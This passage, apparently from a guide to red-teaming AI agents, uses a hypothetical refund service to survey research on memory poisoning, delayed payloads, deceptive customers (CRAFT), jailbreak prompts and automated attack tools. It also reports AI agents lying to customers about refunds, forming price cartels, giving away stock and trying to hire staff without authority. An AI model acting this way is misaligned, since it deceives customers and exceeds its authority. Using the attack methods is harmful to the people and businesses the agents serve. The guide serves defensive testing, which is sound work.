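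The attack succeeded four times out of ten. In the other six cases, the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed its instructions to encourage it to check, the success rate rose to over 80%. Many developers would make that change simply to get better replies, so a test result from before such a change is out of date even if nobody has touched the security settings. The assistant also continued to handle unrelated emails correctly, so checks on its everyday work would not have revealed a problem. Ten emails are too few for a precise rate, but the reason for the failures is more useful than the rate.

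Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that their attack, MINJA, works through ordinary requests, without special access. In the medical version, the requests include a false explanation of why one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent saves its reasoning as an example, then follows that example when someone else asks about the first patient. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack requests and repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' later requests.

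MINJA assumes that all users share one memory, a design many companies would avoid but the refund service uses. MINJA's success also depends on what else is in the memory. As the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset but stayed above 80% on another and in an online shop.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA on smaller models. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but about 7% of the time when it held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. On a small Llama model, success fell from 53% to zero, although the agent still accepted nearly all the poisoned entries. Dong and colleagues had also included ordinary requests, but none in their main tests concerned the victim.

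Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients and searched the memory by matching characters, a cruder method than matching meaning, so they haven't shown that MINJA is harmless in practice. Their results are still a good reason for testers to fill the test copy with realistic notes, because attacking a long-standing customer of the retailer may be harder than attacking one with no history.

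More recent models can be at least as easy to poison. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues hid hostile text in documents that a user asked an assistant to read. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 cases designed to affect later actions. The researchers tested retrieval and use separately because 15 stored memories would have been too few to study. When they combined the stages for systems in which a separate program manages the memory, the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41.0–73.9% of tests. Their figure of 60–89% needs more caution because the abstract describes it as the share of retrieved memories that led to harmful actions, while the introduction describes it as the retrieval rate.

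A poisoned agent can also look competent. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents with clean memories got 91–97% of their tasks right, but poisoned memories moved 55–67% of their answers towards the attacker's target. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those typed by users. For the retailer, this suggests testing the couriers' delivery notes as carefully as the customers' emails.

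Searching the memory for suspicious wording won't catch everything either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that a poisoned entry can read like a normal fact or policy, and recommends checking what the agent has authority to store. For example, a false note that a manager waived a limit may look like dozens of true ones, so the tester can ask whether a customer's email should ever be enough to create such a note. The paper tested only one model, but its argument doesn't depend on which model an agent uses.

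### Delayed payloads

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a payload that arrives in an email and enters an assistant's memory unnoticed. It has no visible effect until the user raises a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. It then makes the assistant send personal information to the attacker. In some memory systems, the user can't inspect the entry. Waiting won't expose the payload unless someone also raises the right subject, so a tester has to vary the subjects of later requests as well as their timing.

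*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compares delayed attacks with immediate ones. In most of its 1,896 cases, the agent encounters hostile content during one request, and a harmless later request triggers the attack. In the rest, which serve as a baseline, the whole attack happens at once. Some of the seven models resisted most of the immediate attacks but were still vulnerable to the delayed ones, and Gemini 3 Flash failed more than half the time under all three delayed strategies. Skills that agents had saved for reuse were more vulnerable overall than memories.

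Their work also shows that testers need the earlier traces, because the trace of the request that causes the harm contains no new hostile content. The researchers found language models too unreliable to judge whole traces, so they wrote fixed rules for each case, such as whether a particular value went to a particular address. When people checked 100 cases independently, they agreed on 97% of the decisions about whether an attack had succeeded.

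The last request has to give the agent a real opportunity to do harm. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) used four separate sessions, with one to plant a false rule about forwarding emails, two for harmless tasks, and one in which the user asked for a draft of a project update. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked the document in 40 runs each. This was weak evidence of resistance, because the user wanted only a draft and the agents sent almost no emails. When Leong supplied the text and asked the agents to send it, they leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 out of 20 runs respectively.

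An earlier experiment of Leong's was misleading because the agents couldn't retrieve the hostile document during the test. Testers should check that an attack's text reached the agent before recording that the attack failed. Leong's rates don't predict what would happen in a real company, because the tools were simulated, the collection held only three documents, and the user told the agent to save any rules it found.

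### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were already trying to influence AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 legitimate companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services. The links typically sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI, which free tools made easy to add. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

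This is good evidence that people attempt these attacks, but not that the attacks cause harm. Microsoft counted prompts rather than altered memories, and says the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. Its researchers showed a saved entry in a demonstration with a fictional website, but the example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract because of a poisoned assistant is hypothetical. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot. The report establishes that people are trying to write false memories and that this can work, but it does not count how many memories went through all four stages and changed what someone bought.

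The report should still affect what testers try. These companies wanted a recommendation rather than a password or a payment, so a filter for obviously criminal requests could easily miss theirs. Similarly, a supplier might want the retailer's agents to remember that its kettles rarely arrive broken, which would lead the agents to doubt customers who honestly report a broken one.

### A test for the refund service

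The tester first takes a snapshot of everything that lasts between sessions: the shared memory, files, saved skills, scheduled tasks, and order and payment records. A second snapshot after the hostile email shows what changed. Some systems use a separate program to review conversations afterwards and decide what to save, so a snapshot taken before it runs would show a clean memory. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the hostile content is already in the system by the time this program runs.

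Snapshots also save work. Once a note is in the memory, the tester can restore that state twenty times and start a later session from each copy, varying the customer, subject and date.

The tester uses a harmless marker as the payload. Instead of waiving the monthly limit, the planted note might say that refunds to a test customer should carry the reference "heron". If the word appears in the payment record, text from an email has passed through the memory and affected a payment. If each planted note uses a different word, the tester can tell which one worked. The marker proves that a path exists but doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed, since a model may follow a request about a reference more readily than one about money. Leong gives a similar warning about harmless substitutes. The tester can then try a false waiver with imaginary money in the same test copy.

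The tester then compares several runs:

| Run | What the tester changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Sends the same emails without the hostile sentence | Errors and drift that occur without an attack |
| Poisoned | Includes the hostile sentence | The effect of the attack |
| Summarised | Lets the system condense its memory before the next claim | Whether the note survives, and in what form |
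| Note deleted | Removes the note but leaves the original email | Whether an agent can recover the instruction |
| Note and email deleted | Removes both | Whether another copy exists |

The control run should be as long as the poisoned one. Leong's control was a single session, which could show whether a model leaked data without prompting but not whether weeks of normal notes would change its behaviour. If the retailer's supervisor approves 5% of doubtful claims in the first simulated month and 15% in the third, with no attacker and the same mix of claims, the problem is drift. Without a control of that length, a tester might blame the planted note for the whole increase.

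Summarising can remove a poisoned note or make it worse. For example, "The customer says a manager waived the limit" might become "limit waived", which omits the source of the claim. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack because it worked only if the agent saved the same entry hundreds of times, which even simple deduplication would prevent. An attack that works before such routine maintenance may fail after it, so the tester should record both results.

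Deletion does not always stop the attack. In Leong's main experiment, removing the tool that recalled saved facts stopped the attack on eight of nine models. But in another experiment, models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI reconstructed the instruction from the original document and leaked data in 32.5–97.5% of runs. If the refund agents can search old emails or delivery notes, an employee who deletes a false note may leave other copies for them to find.

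Finally, the tester needs to write down a stopping rule before the first run. Without one, testers tend to stop when they get bored or find something, which distorts their picture of the risk. For example, the tester could stop when the marker reaches the payment record, or after 16 later sessions in which the note was present and the customer made a relevant claim. With the invented probabilities from earlier, a tester who ran 16 such sessions would miss a note that can work about 4% of the time. Rarer effects need more sessions, and calculating confidence limits from repeated runs takes further statistics.

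### Simulated weeks and real ones

To avoid waiting until December, the tester can use a simulated clock. Every part of the service has to read it, including the agents, the memory's expiry rules, the scheduled tasks, the order database and the payment tool. If only the date in the agents' instructions changes, the supervisor may be working with a December date while the payment tool still applies November's limit. The tester would then see failures that can't happen in the live service, or miss real ones.

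With a consistent clock, a team can rerun three months of refunds many times, changing one thing each time. It can submit one claim a minute before the monthly limit resets and another a minute after. Testers practically need this control for delayed payloads with many possible conditions, because some conditions, such as the month being December, occur only once a year in real time.

A real campaign of several weeks includes events that a simulation leaves out unless someone thinks to add them. Customers ask odd questions, staff correct notes by hand, the software that condenses the memory falls behind on a busy day, and an employee may notice the planted note and delete it. Adversa AI's advice and the EU's 12-week minimum for some financial firms both support tests of this length. But a campaign is slow and gives only one sequence of events. If the model's supplier releases an update partway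 through, the tester should treat the weeks before and after it as separate tests.

The experiments described here provide little help in choosing between simulated time and a real campaign. None of them compares the two, and their delays are mostly gaps between sessions or requests rather than weeks. The two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues came closer to normal use, but it was meant to find failures of any kind, not delayed attacks in particular.

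For the retailer, most of the work probably belongs in simulated time, where the team can repeat a failed attack in minutes. A real-time campaign is worth the wait for the few paths that reached the payment tool, and the team should take a snapshot every night while it runs. If the marker disappears in the third week, the team can find the night it went missing and check whether the software condensed it, an employee deleted it, or the supervisor stopped retrieving it.

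## When does an agent follow its rules and still harm the business?

The refund service can lose money even when every email, approval and payment is in order, with no planted note or double payment in the records. Security testers call this a business-logic flaw. OWASP, which publishes free guidance on software security, defines it in *Business logic vulnerability* as a way of using an application's legitimate processing flow that harms the business. Most other security problems come from a broken or missing control, such as a login that anyone can bypass.

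MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, says automated tools have trouble finding these flaws because they cause no clear error in the code, and telling them from proper behaviour takes knowledge of the business. The entry covers eight types of weakness. Some have already appeared in the refund service, such as paying one claim twice or looking up an order for anyone who types its number, and a programmer can fix each of those at the step that causes it. Flaws are harder to find when every action is permitted and only the sequence or the total defeats the purpose. For example, two supervisors each approved a batch that fit within the daily budget, but the two batches together exceeded it.

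With agents, this can happen in three ways, which need different repairs:

| Cause | Example in the refund service | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits a permitted process | Customers learn that nobody asks for a photo of the damage | Change the process |
| The agent pursues a poor measure of success | The retailer rates the supervisor on how fast it closes claims, and approving is faster than investigating | Change the measure |
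| The written policy omits something staff took for granted | A clerk would have phoned the warehouse after ten cracked kettles in a week, but the supervisor's instructions don't mention it | Write the rule down and enforce it |

### A month of refunds within policy

Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 orders a month and the average refund is $45. It refunded 2% of orders before it introduced the agents, and six months later it refunds 9%.

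Before: 10,000 × 0.02 × $45 = $9,000 a month

After: 10,000 × 0.09 × $45 = $40,500 a month

The extra 700 refunds cost $31,500 a month, but all 900 refunds follow the written rules. Each customer reported damage within 30 days, no payment exceeded the item's price, and nobody received more than $300. A tester who read all 900 traces one at a time would find only correct decisions.

The rise is obvious from the monthly total. If each order has an independent 2% chance of a refund, refunds should average 200 a month, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). Even 250 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But none of the four agents sees the total, and neither does a red team that works only from traces.

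The total doesn't show why refunds rose, though. Customers may have told one another that the service never asks for a photo. The $300 limit would do little to stop this, because a customer can claim six $45 refunds a month without reaching it, and 117 such customers would account for all 700 extra refunds. The supervisor may instead be approving doubtful claims to close them quickly. Or the kettles may really be arriving broken because the factory changed the packaging, in which case the refunds are right and the retailer should talk to the factory.

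The tester can start to tell these explanations apart by sorting the refunds by product, customer and courier. Six claims each from 117 new accounts would suggest fraud, while 650 claims for the same kettle from 650 long-standing customers would suggest bad packaging. Someone who works in refunds would probably think of packaging first, while a security tester would probably think of fraud.

### Exploiting a process that works as designed

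Most of the evidence on dishonest customers concerns agents that break their rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated attacker called CRAFT. The paper adapts tau-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent must follow company policy while talking to a simulated customer and using tools. It uses 20 of the test's 50 airline tasks, all chosen because the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

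CRAFT divides the work among four agents. One picks out the parts of the policy that matter for the request, another plans a deception, and a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning. The last one holds the conversation. It might claim that the airline cancelled the flight, for example, and keep quiet about the type of ticket. The researchers ran each task four times, here with GPT-4o as both the attacker and the airline's agent:

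| Attacker | Success rate per run | Tasks on which at least one of four runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |
| CRAFT without its analysis of the policy | 55.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 13 of 20 |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 14 of 20 |
| A customer with no strategy | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known prompt for getting round a model's safety rules | 35.0% | 10 of 20 |

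The well-known prompt did worse than no strategy at all. Analysing the policy raised CRAFT's success rate from 55% to 70%, which is some of the most direct evidence that knowing the business helps an attacker. But that gain is only 12 more successes in 80 runs, on 20 tasks. The attacker was a program, and the test used a model that is now old. CRAFT also had the airline's complete policy, which real customers may not have.

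The airline's agent broke its policy because it accepted a false story. The refund service is in a worse position because its policy allows refunds for damaged goods, and the customer's word is the only evidence of damage. A customer can get a refund by lying, without persuading the supervisor to break any rule.

Nakash and colleagues also tested 30 shopping tasks in which the policy required the agent to verify the customer's identity with a tool before doing anything sensitive. CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip this check in only 2.5% of runs, although Qwen2.5, an open model, skipped it in 31.7%. Giving the agent a way to check the facts itself probably makes a rule easier to keep, but the shopping and airline tasks differ in other ways too. Reminding agents of the relevant policy before every reply helped less. CRAFT succeeded less often on a single attempt, but still succeeded more than 80% of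 the time when it had four attempts.

Someone can also profit from an agent without lying to it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which agents buy for customers from agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The buying agents were supposed to find the cheapest business that met every requirement, but all the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60–100% of the time. The researchers put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in their mildest case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5.

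Bansal and colleagues also had businesses use fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. A red team that tested only for hostile text would have rated this model very highly.

Suppose the retailer has an agent that buys kettles from three suppliers. An expensive supplier with a fast automatic reply could win most of the orders, and every trace would show a reasonable purchase. The tester can check for this by sending the agent the same three offers in a different order and seeing whether its choice changes. The size of the effect in real purchasing is unknown, partly because the simulated agents could not learn from earlier purchases.

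### When the measure is wrong

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. Claudius had given too many discounts in the first phase, so the researchers added a second agent as its chief executive. This agent set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss.

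Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive, though someone who measured only discounts would have called the chief executive a success. The experiment can't show which view is right, because the company also changed the model, the tools and the instructions along the way.

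If the retailer rates its supervisor on the amount it refunds, the supervisor can meet its target by moving the cost to store credits, replacements or discounts on later orders. The tester should therefore count these as well as refunds.

Measuring total money avoids this problem, but an agent can still score well while deceiving customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation, also from Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year and deals with difficult suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The main score is its final bank balance. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that Andon Labs found Opus 4.6 had lied to customers about refunds. In the competitive version, Opus 4.6 also formed a cartel to fix prices, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start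 Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A later model, Claude Opus 5, paid customers a total of $8.54 across six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Not paying a refund raises the final balance unless angry customers cost the simulated business more than the refund. A real retailer may lose customers and face disputed card payments months later. A supervisor rated on customer satisfaction will tend to pay people who are owed nothing, and one rated on money saved will tend to refuse refunds to people with broken kettles. So the tester has to find out what the supervisor is instructed to achieve and which score the developers use to choose between versions of it.

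### Rules that nobody wrote down

The first phase of Project Vend ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). Claudius offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but went back to offering them within days. Anthropic reports that it also sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In the second phase, the researchers made sure Claudius could always see what each item had cost.

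Some of the missing rules were laws. In the second phase, an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until someone mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone.

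These stories come from one small shop and were chosen by the company that ran it, and many of the customers were trying to cause trouble, so they can't show how often policies leave out something important. They do illustrate what tends to be missing, such as rules against selling at a loss or hiring people on the spot, which employers rarely spell out for a shop assistant.

Making Claudius follow a procedure was among the changes that helped most. Before quoting a price or delivery time, it had to check both with its research tools. Prices went up and promised deliveries got slower, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. The retailer's experienced refund clerks also have such memory, and much of it was probably never included in the supervisor's instructions.

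### Turning staff knowledge into tests

According to OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, vulnerability scanners can't detect business-logic flaws, so finding them depends on the tester's skill and creativity. No single checklist will suit every application either, according to G5 Cyber Security's copy of an OWASP security standard. The tester has to get the necessary knowledge from the process owners, the people responsible for each part of the work. At the retailer, these might be the head of refunds, the warehouse manager and someone from the fraud department.

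Asking them about exceptions is more useful than asking what the rules are, which will mostly produce the written policy. For example, a red teamer could ask which claims clerks showed to a colleague before paying, what the last dishonest customer did, and which monthly figure would worry them first.

The tester then turns the answers into invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever sequence of actions occurs. OWASP's standard includes a general version of this, requiring applications to enforce appropriate limits on particular business actions. The interviews supply the particulars:

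| What the process owner explains | Invariant | How the tester attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get a refund or a replacement, never both | No order receives both | Requests a refund while a replacement is on its way |
| The $300 limit was meant for households | One household receives at most $300 a month | Claims from several accounts at one address |
| Clerks ask for a photo if an item costs over $100 | No refund for such an item goes out without a new photo | Sends the same photo with two claims |
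| A jump in breakages means a call to the warehouse | A person reviews the cause before refunds pass 3% of the month's orders | Submits many small, plausible claims for different products |

The last invariant requires a person to look into refunds before the rate reaches 9%. It still allows a rate that high, because a bad batch of kettles could make it the right one. In the earlier example, someone would have investigated at the 300th refund of the month instead of discovering 900 at the end.

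Thinking of the attacks takes imagination, but a short program can check the results. After every test run, it can go through the ledger and the order records and list each invariant that failed. This finds losses that don't show up in any single trace. The retailer can later build the same checks into the payment tool.

A domain expert and a security tester would find different problems with the household limit. The expert knows that a student residence can have 200 honest customers at one address, so a strict limit per address would block most of them. The tester knows that the code may treat "Flat 2" and "Apartment 2" as different households, and that two claims submitted at the same moment might both pass the check. Each might miss what the other finds, because the expert might never think to test whether the software applies the rule correctly and the tester might never question the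 rule itself.

Experts should also help judge the results, which doesn't always happen. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI developers often used domain experts to collect data but gave them little part in design or decisions. A security tester who finds that the service will pay a doubtful $45 claim may well rate this as minor, but the head of refunds knows the retailer's margins and can work out the effect on profit. If 10,000 orders earn the retailer $45,000 a month before refunds, and each $45 refund is a complete loss, the rise in the refund rate from 2% to 9% cuts monthly profit from $36,000 to $4,500.

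The expert should count the agent's promises as well as its payments. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about claiming a reduced bereavement fare, and ordered it to compensate him. The retailer should likewise assume that it may have to bear the loss if its reception agent promises a refund the policy doesn't allow.

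### Isn't this quality assurance?

Much of this work is ordinary testing. The retailer's own testers could discover that a shop gives nearly all its customers a staff discount, or that a buying agent always takes the first offer, by running the system on realistic cases and comparing the results with what the business wanted. Even the dishonest requests in tau-bench needed little cunning. The customer with no strategy succeeded at least once on 12 of the 20 airline tasks, compared with 17 for CRAFT.

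An adversary can greatly increase how often a flaw causes a loss. Suppose one order in every 10,000 accidentally results in both a refund and a replacement. This costs the retailer about $45 a month, so a quality team could reasonably postpone fixing it. But if 100 people learn to trigger the error and each does so six times a month, it costs $27,000 a month. Ordinary testing estimates how often a fault occurs in normal use, which is a poor guide once someone benefits from causing it.

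Adversaries also keep trying, and they learn from one another. Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the newspaper's account, reports that Claudius kept strictly to its rules when only a handful of staff were in the chat. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free giveaway. Another told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule. Within days it had given away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost over $1,000.

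Claudius could spend up to $80 on a purchase without approval. It could also set its own prices, and apparently nothing stopped it from setting them to zero. A quality team that watched the first few days, when there were only a few well-behaved customers, might have concluded that the controls were adequate. A shopkeeper could have suggested the missing rule, that nothing sells below cost unless a person approves it, and an adversary would quickly have shown that the shop needed it.

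The retailer's quality team can test ordinary claims and list every odd result, including the ones too rare to be worth fixing. The red team can then go through the list with the head of refunds and ask whether a customer could cause each one on purpose, how many times a month, and for how much money.

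## Which of these skills can automated attack tools replace?

The retailer's red team now has ten paths to test, six faults to cause, weeks of simulated claims to run and a list of invariants to check after every run. Many of the tests need twenty repeats or more. A small team can't do all this by hand, so software will have to do much of it. Current tools are good at producing and repeating hostile prompts, and some can pursue an attack from one agent to another. There is much less evidence that they can decide what to attack or recognise a loss to the business.

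### What people achieve in competitions

The AI security company Gray Swan has collected a great deal of data on human attackers through public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month-long competition from spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, including one where the attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts made an agent break its policy, and every model broke every policy in the test at least once. Counted by session rather than by attempt, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

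A later competition covered only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

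The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants hijacked every model at least once. Even a 0.5% success rate gave them a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended.

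Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more to see which ones transfer to models other than the one they first beat. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler tricks.

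A red team should therefore save any attack that beats the strongest model it can test. Software can replay the attack against other models, and should do so several times, because many attacks in this study didn't work reliably even on the model they first beat.

Finding such an attack seems to take unusual skill. One template, which presents the agent's task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of it.

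Prompt skill clearly still matters, but these results reveal little about the other skills because the organisers had already done the work that requires them. In the later competition, attackers could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action to aim for, and had one fixed place to put hostile text. The agent responded for only one turn. Nobody had to map a system, exploit a delay between two agents, wait weeks for a stored note to take effect, or work out what would hurt a business. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need separate reconnaissance. The earlier competition allowed longer conversations, but it also set the goals in advance and used simulated tools.

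Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty for indirect injections against production agent harnesses. The bounty's results should show more clearly how much an attacker gains from understanding the software around the model.

### Why 69.5% beats 47.6%

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures that most favour automation. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 hacking challenges from the website Crucible, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden code. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

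These success rates treat one user's work on one challenge as a single case, however many attempts it took. Only 2% of individual attempts worked. A case counted as automated if software did any of the work. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked by hand in some sessions. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

Users also chose whether to automate. People who can program an attack probably know more about security than the average visitor, and they are unlikely to write a program unless they plan to persist. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. Someone who tried two unsuccessful prompts out of curiosity and then left would count as a manual failure. If every attempt, manual or automated, had a 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and 472 almost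 always. Persistence alone could therefore produce a large gap in success rates, even if the automated attacks were no better than the manual ones.

Mulla and colleagues acknowledge some of this selection bias. For example, successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones took 11.6, but few people would write a program for something they could solve at once. All the authors worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells red-teaming software.

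The study is still good evidence that persistence helps, and software is much better at it than people are. In one challenge, a program got data out of a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person extracted a secret in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a guessing game.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes the opposite, that humans consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models, especially when defences change or depend on context. Both claims could be true, because they probably compare automated methods with different groups of people. A contestant playing for prize money is much harder to beat than the average visitor to a free website.

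### Leaving the work to a model

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), also from Dreadnode, tested how well language models could carry out attacks on their own. It gave them 70 Crucible challenges with some starter code, and let each model run programs and revise its approach for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten runs at each challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs.

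The leading models averaged 49% on prompt injection, but even the best scored below 26% on challenges that required exploiting the surrounding system and on model inversion (working out private training data from a model's answers). This fits the idea that software is taking over prompt writing first. However, the two lower-scoring categories had only five challenges each, and the gap may have narrowed since, because far more capable models have appeared. The benchmark has no category for agents that pass work to one another.

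Dawson and colleagues also claim that models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. Mulla and colleagues, who studied the same website, timed people from their first attempt to their successful one, including breaks. If Dawson and colleagues did the same, part of that advantage comes from counting people's breaks, including sleep.

In a third Dreadnode paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that also automates the work around the attack. It takes an instruction in plain language, chooses from over 45 attack methods, writes the necessary program, runs it and grades the results. They used it to test Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals, mostly requests for harmful or biased text. The agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

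The paper reports a success rate of about 85%, but its table lists 401 full successes (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches the tool's 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks succeeded even partly, so the other 152 findings, all rated low in severity, were apparently refusals. A manager who saw only the 85% would think the model much more vulnerable than it was. The same model also served as both attacker and judge. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can invent or exaggerate failures, and their software lets a person correct the grades.

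Dheekonda and colleagues didn't compare their agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, so their claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours rests on their own experience. The claim seems plausible for attacks on a single chatbot. But the case study doesn't show whether the agent could work out how to attack the refund service, where someone first has to notice that couriers can write to the order database. The researchers themselves leave people to decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept.

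### AI agents against professional testers

For conventional security skills, there is a direct comparison with professionals. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, let ten professionals and several AI agents test a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers also built their own multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component checks their findings. The total score rewarded both severe flaws and technically difficult ones. These are some of the results:

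| Participant | Findings submitted | Share that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, a programming agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
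| CyAgent, an earlier security agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS came second overall, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But it submitted false findings, which eight of the ten professionals did not, and checking them reduces that saving. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces.

GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in the ARTEMIS harness as in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS improves planning and execution without adding security knowledge. Some of the human skill therefore went into building the harness. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck early.

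This is strong evidence that agents can do much of an ordinary penetration test, and newer models would probably do better. It is weaker evidence that they can red team other agents, since the target was a computer network, where getting administrator access to a server is an obvious success. A successful attack on an agent can be harder to recognize. For example, a $45 refund looks the same in the ledger whether or not the customer's kettle was broken.

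Buyers also can't rely on benchmark scores to choose a tool. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current benchmarks give limited guidance on which penetration-testing agents will do best on real targets. Most of these researchers work for the security company Ethiack, but the fivefold range in the scores above, from three systems tested on the same network, suggests that the choice of tool can make a large difference.

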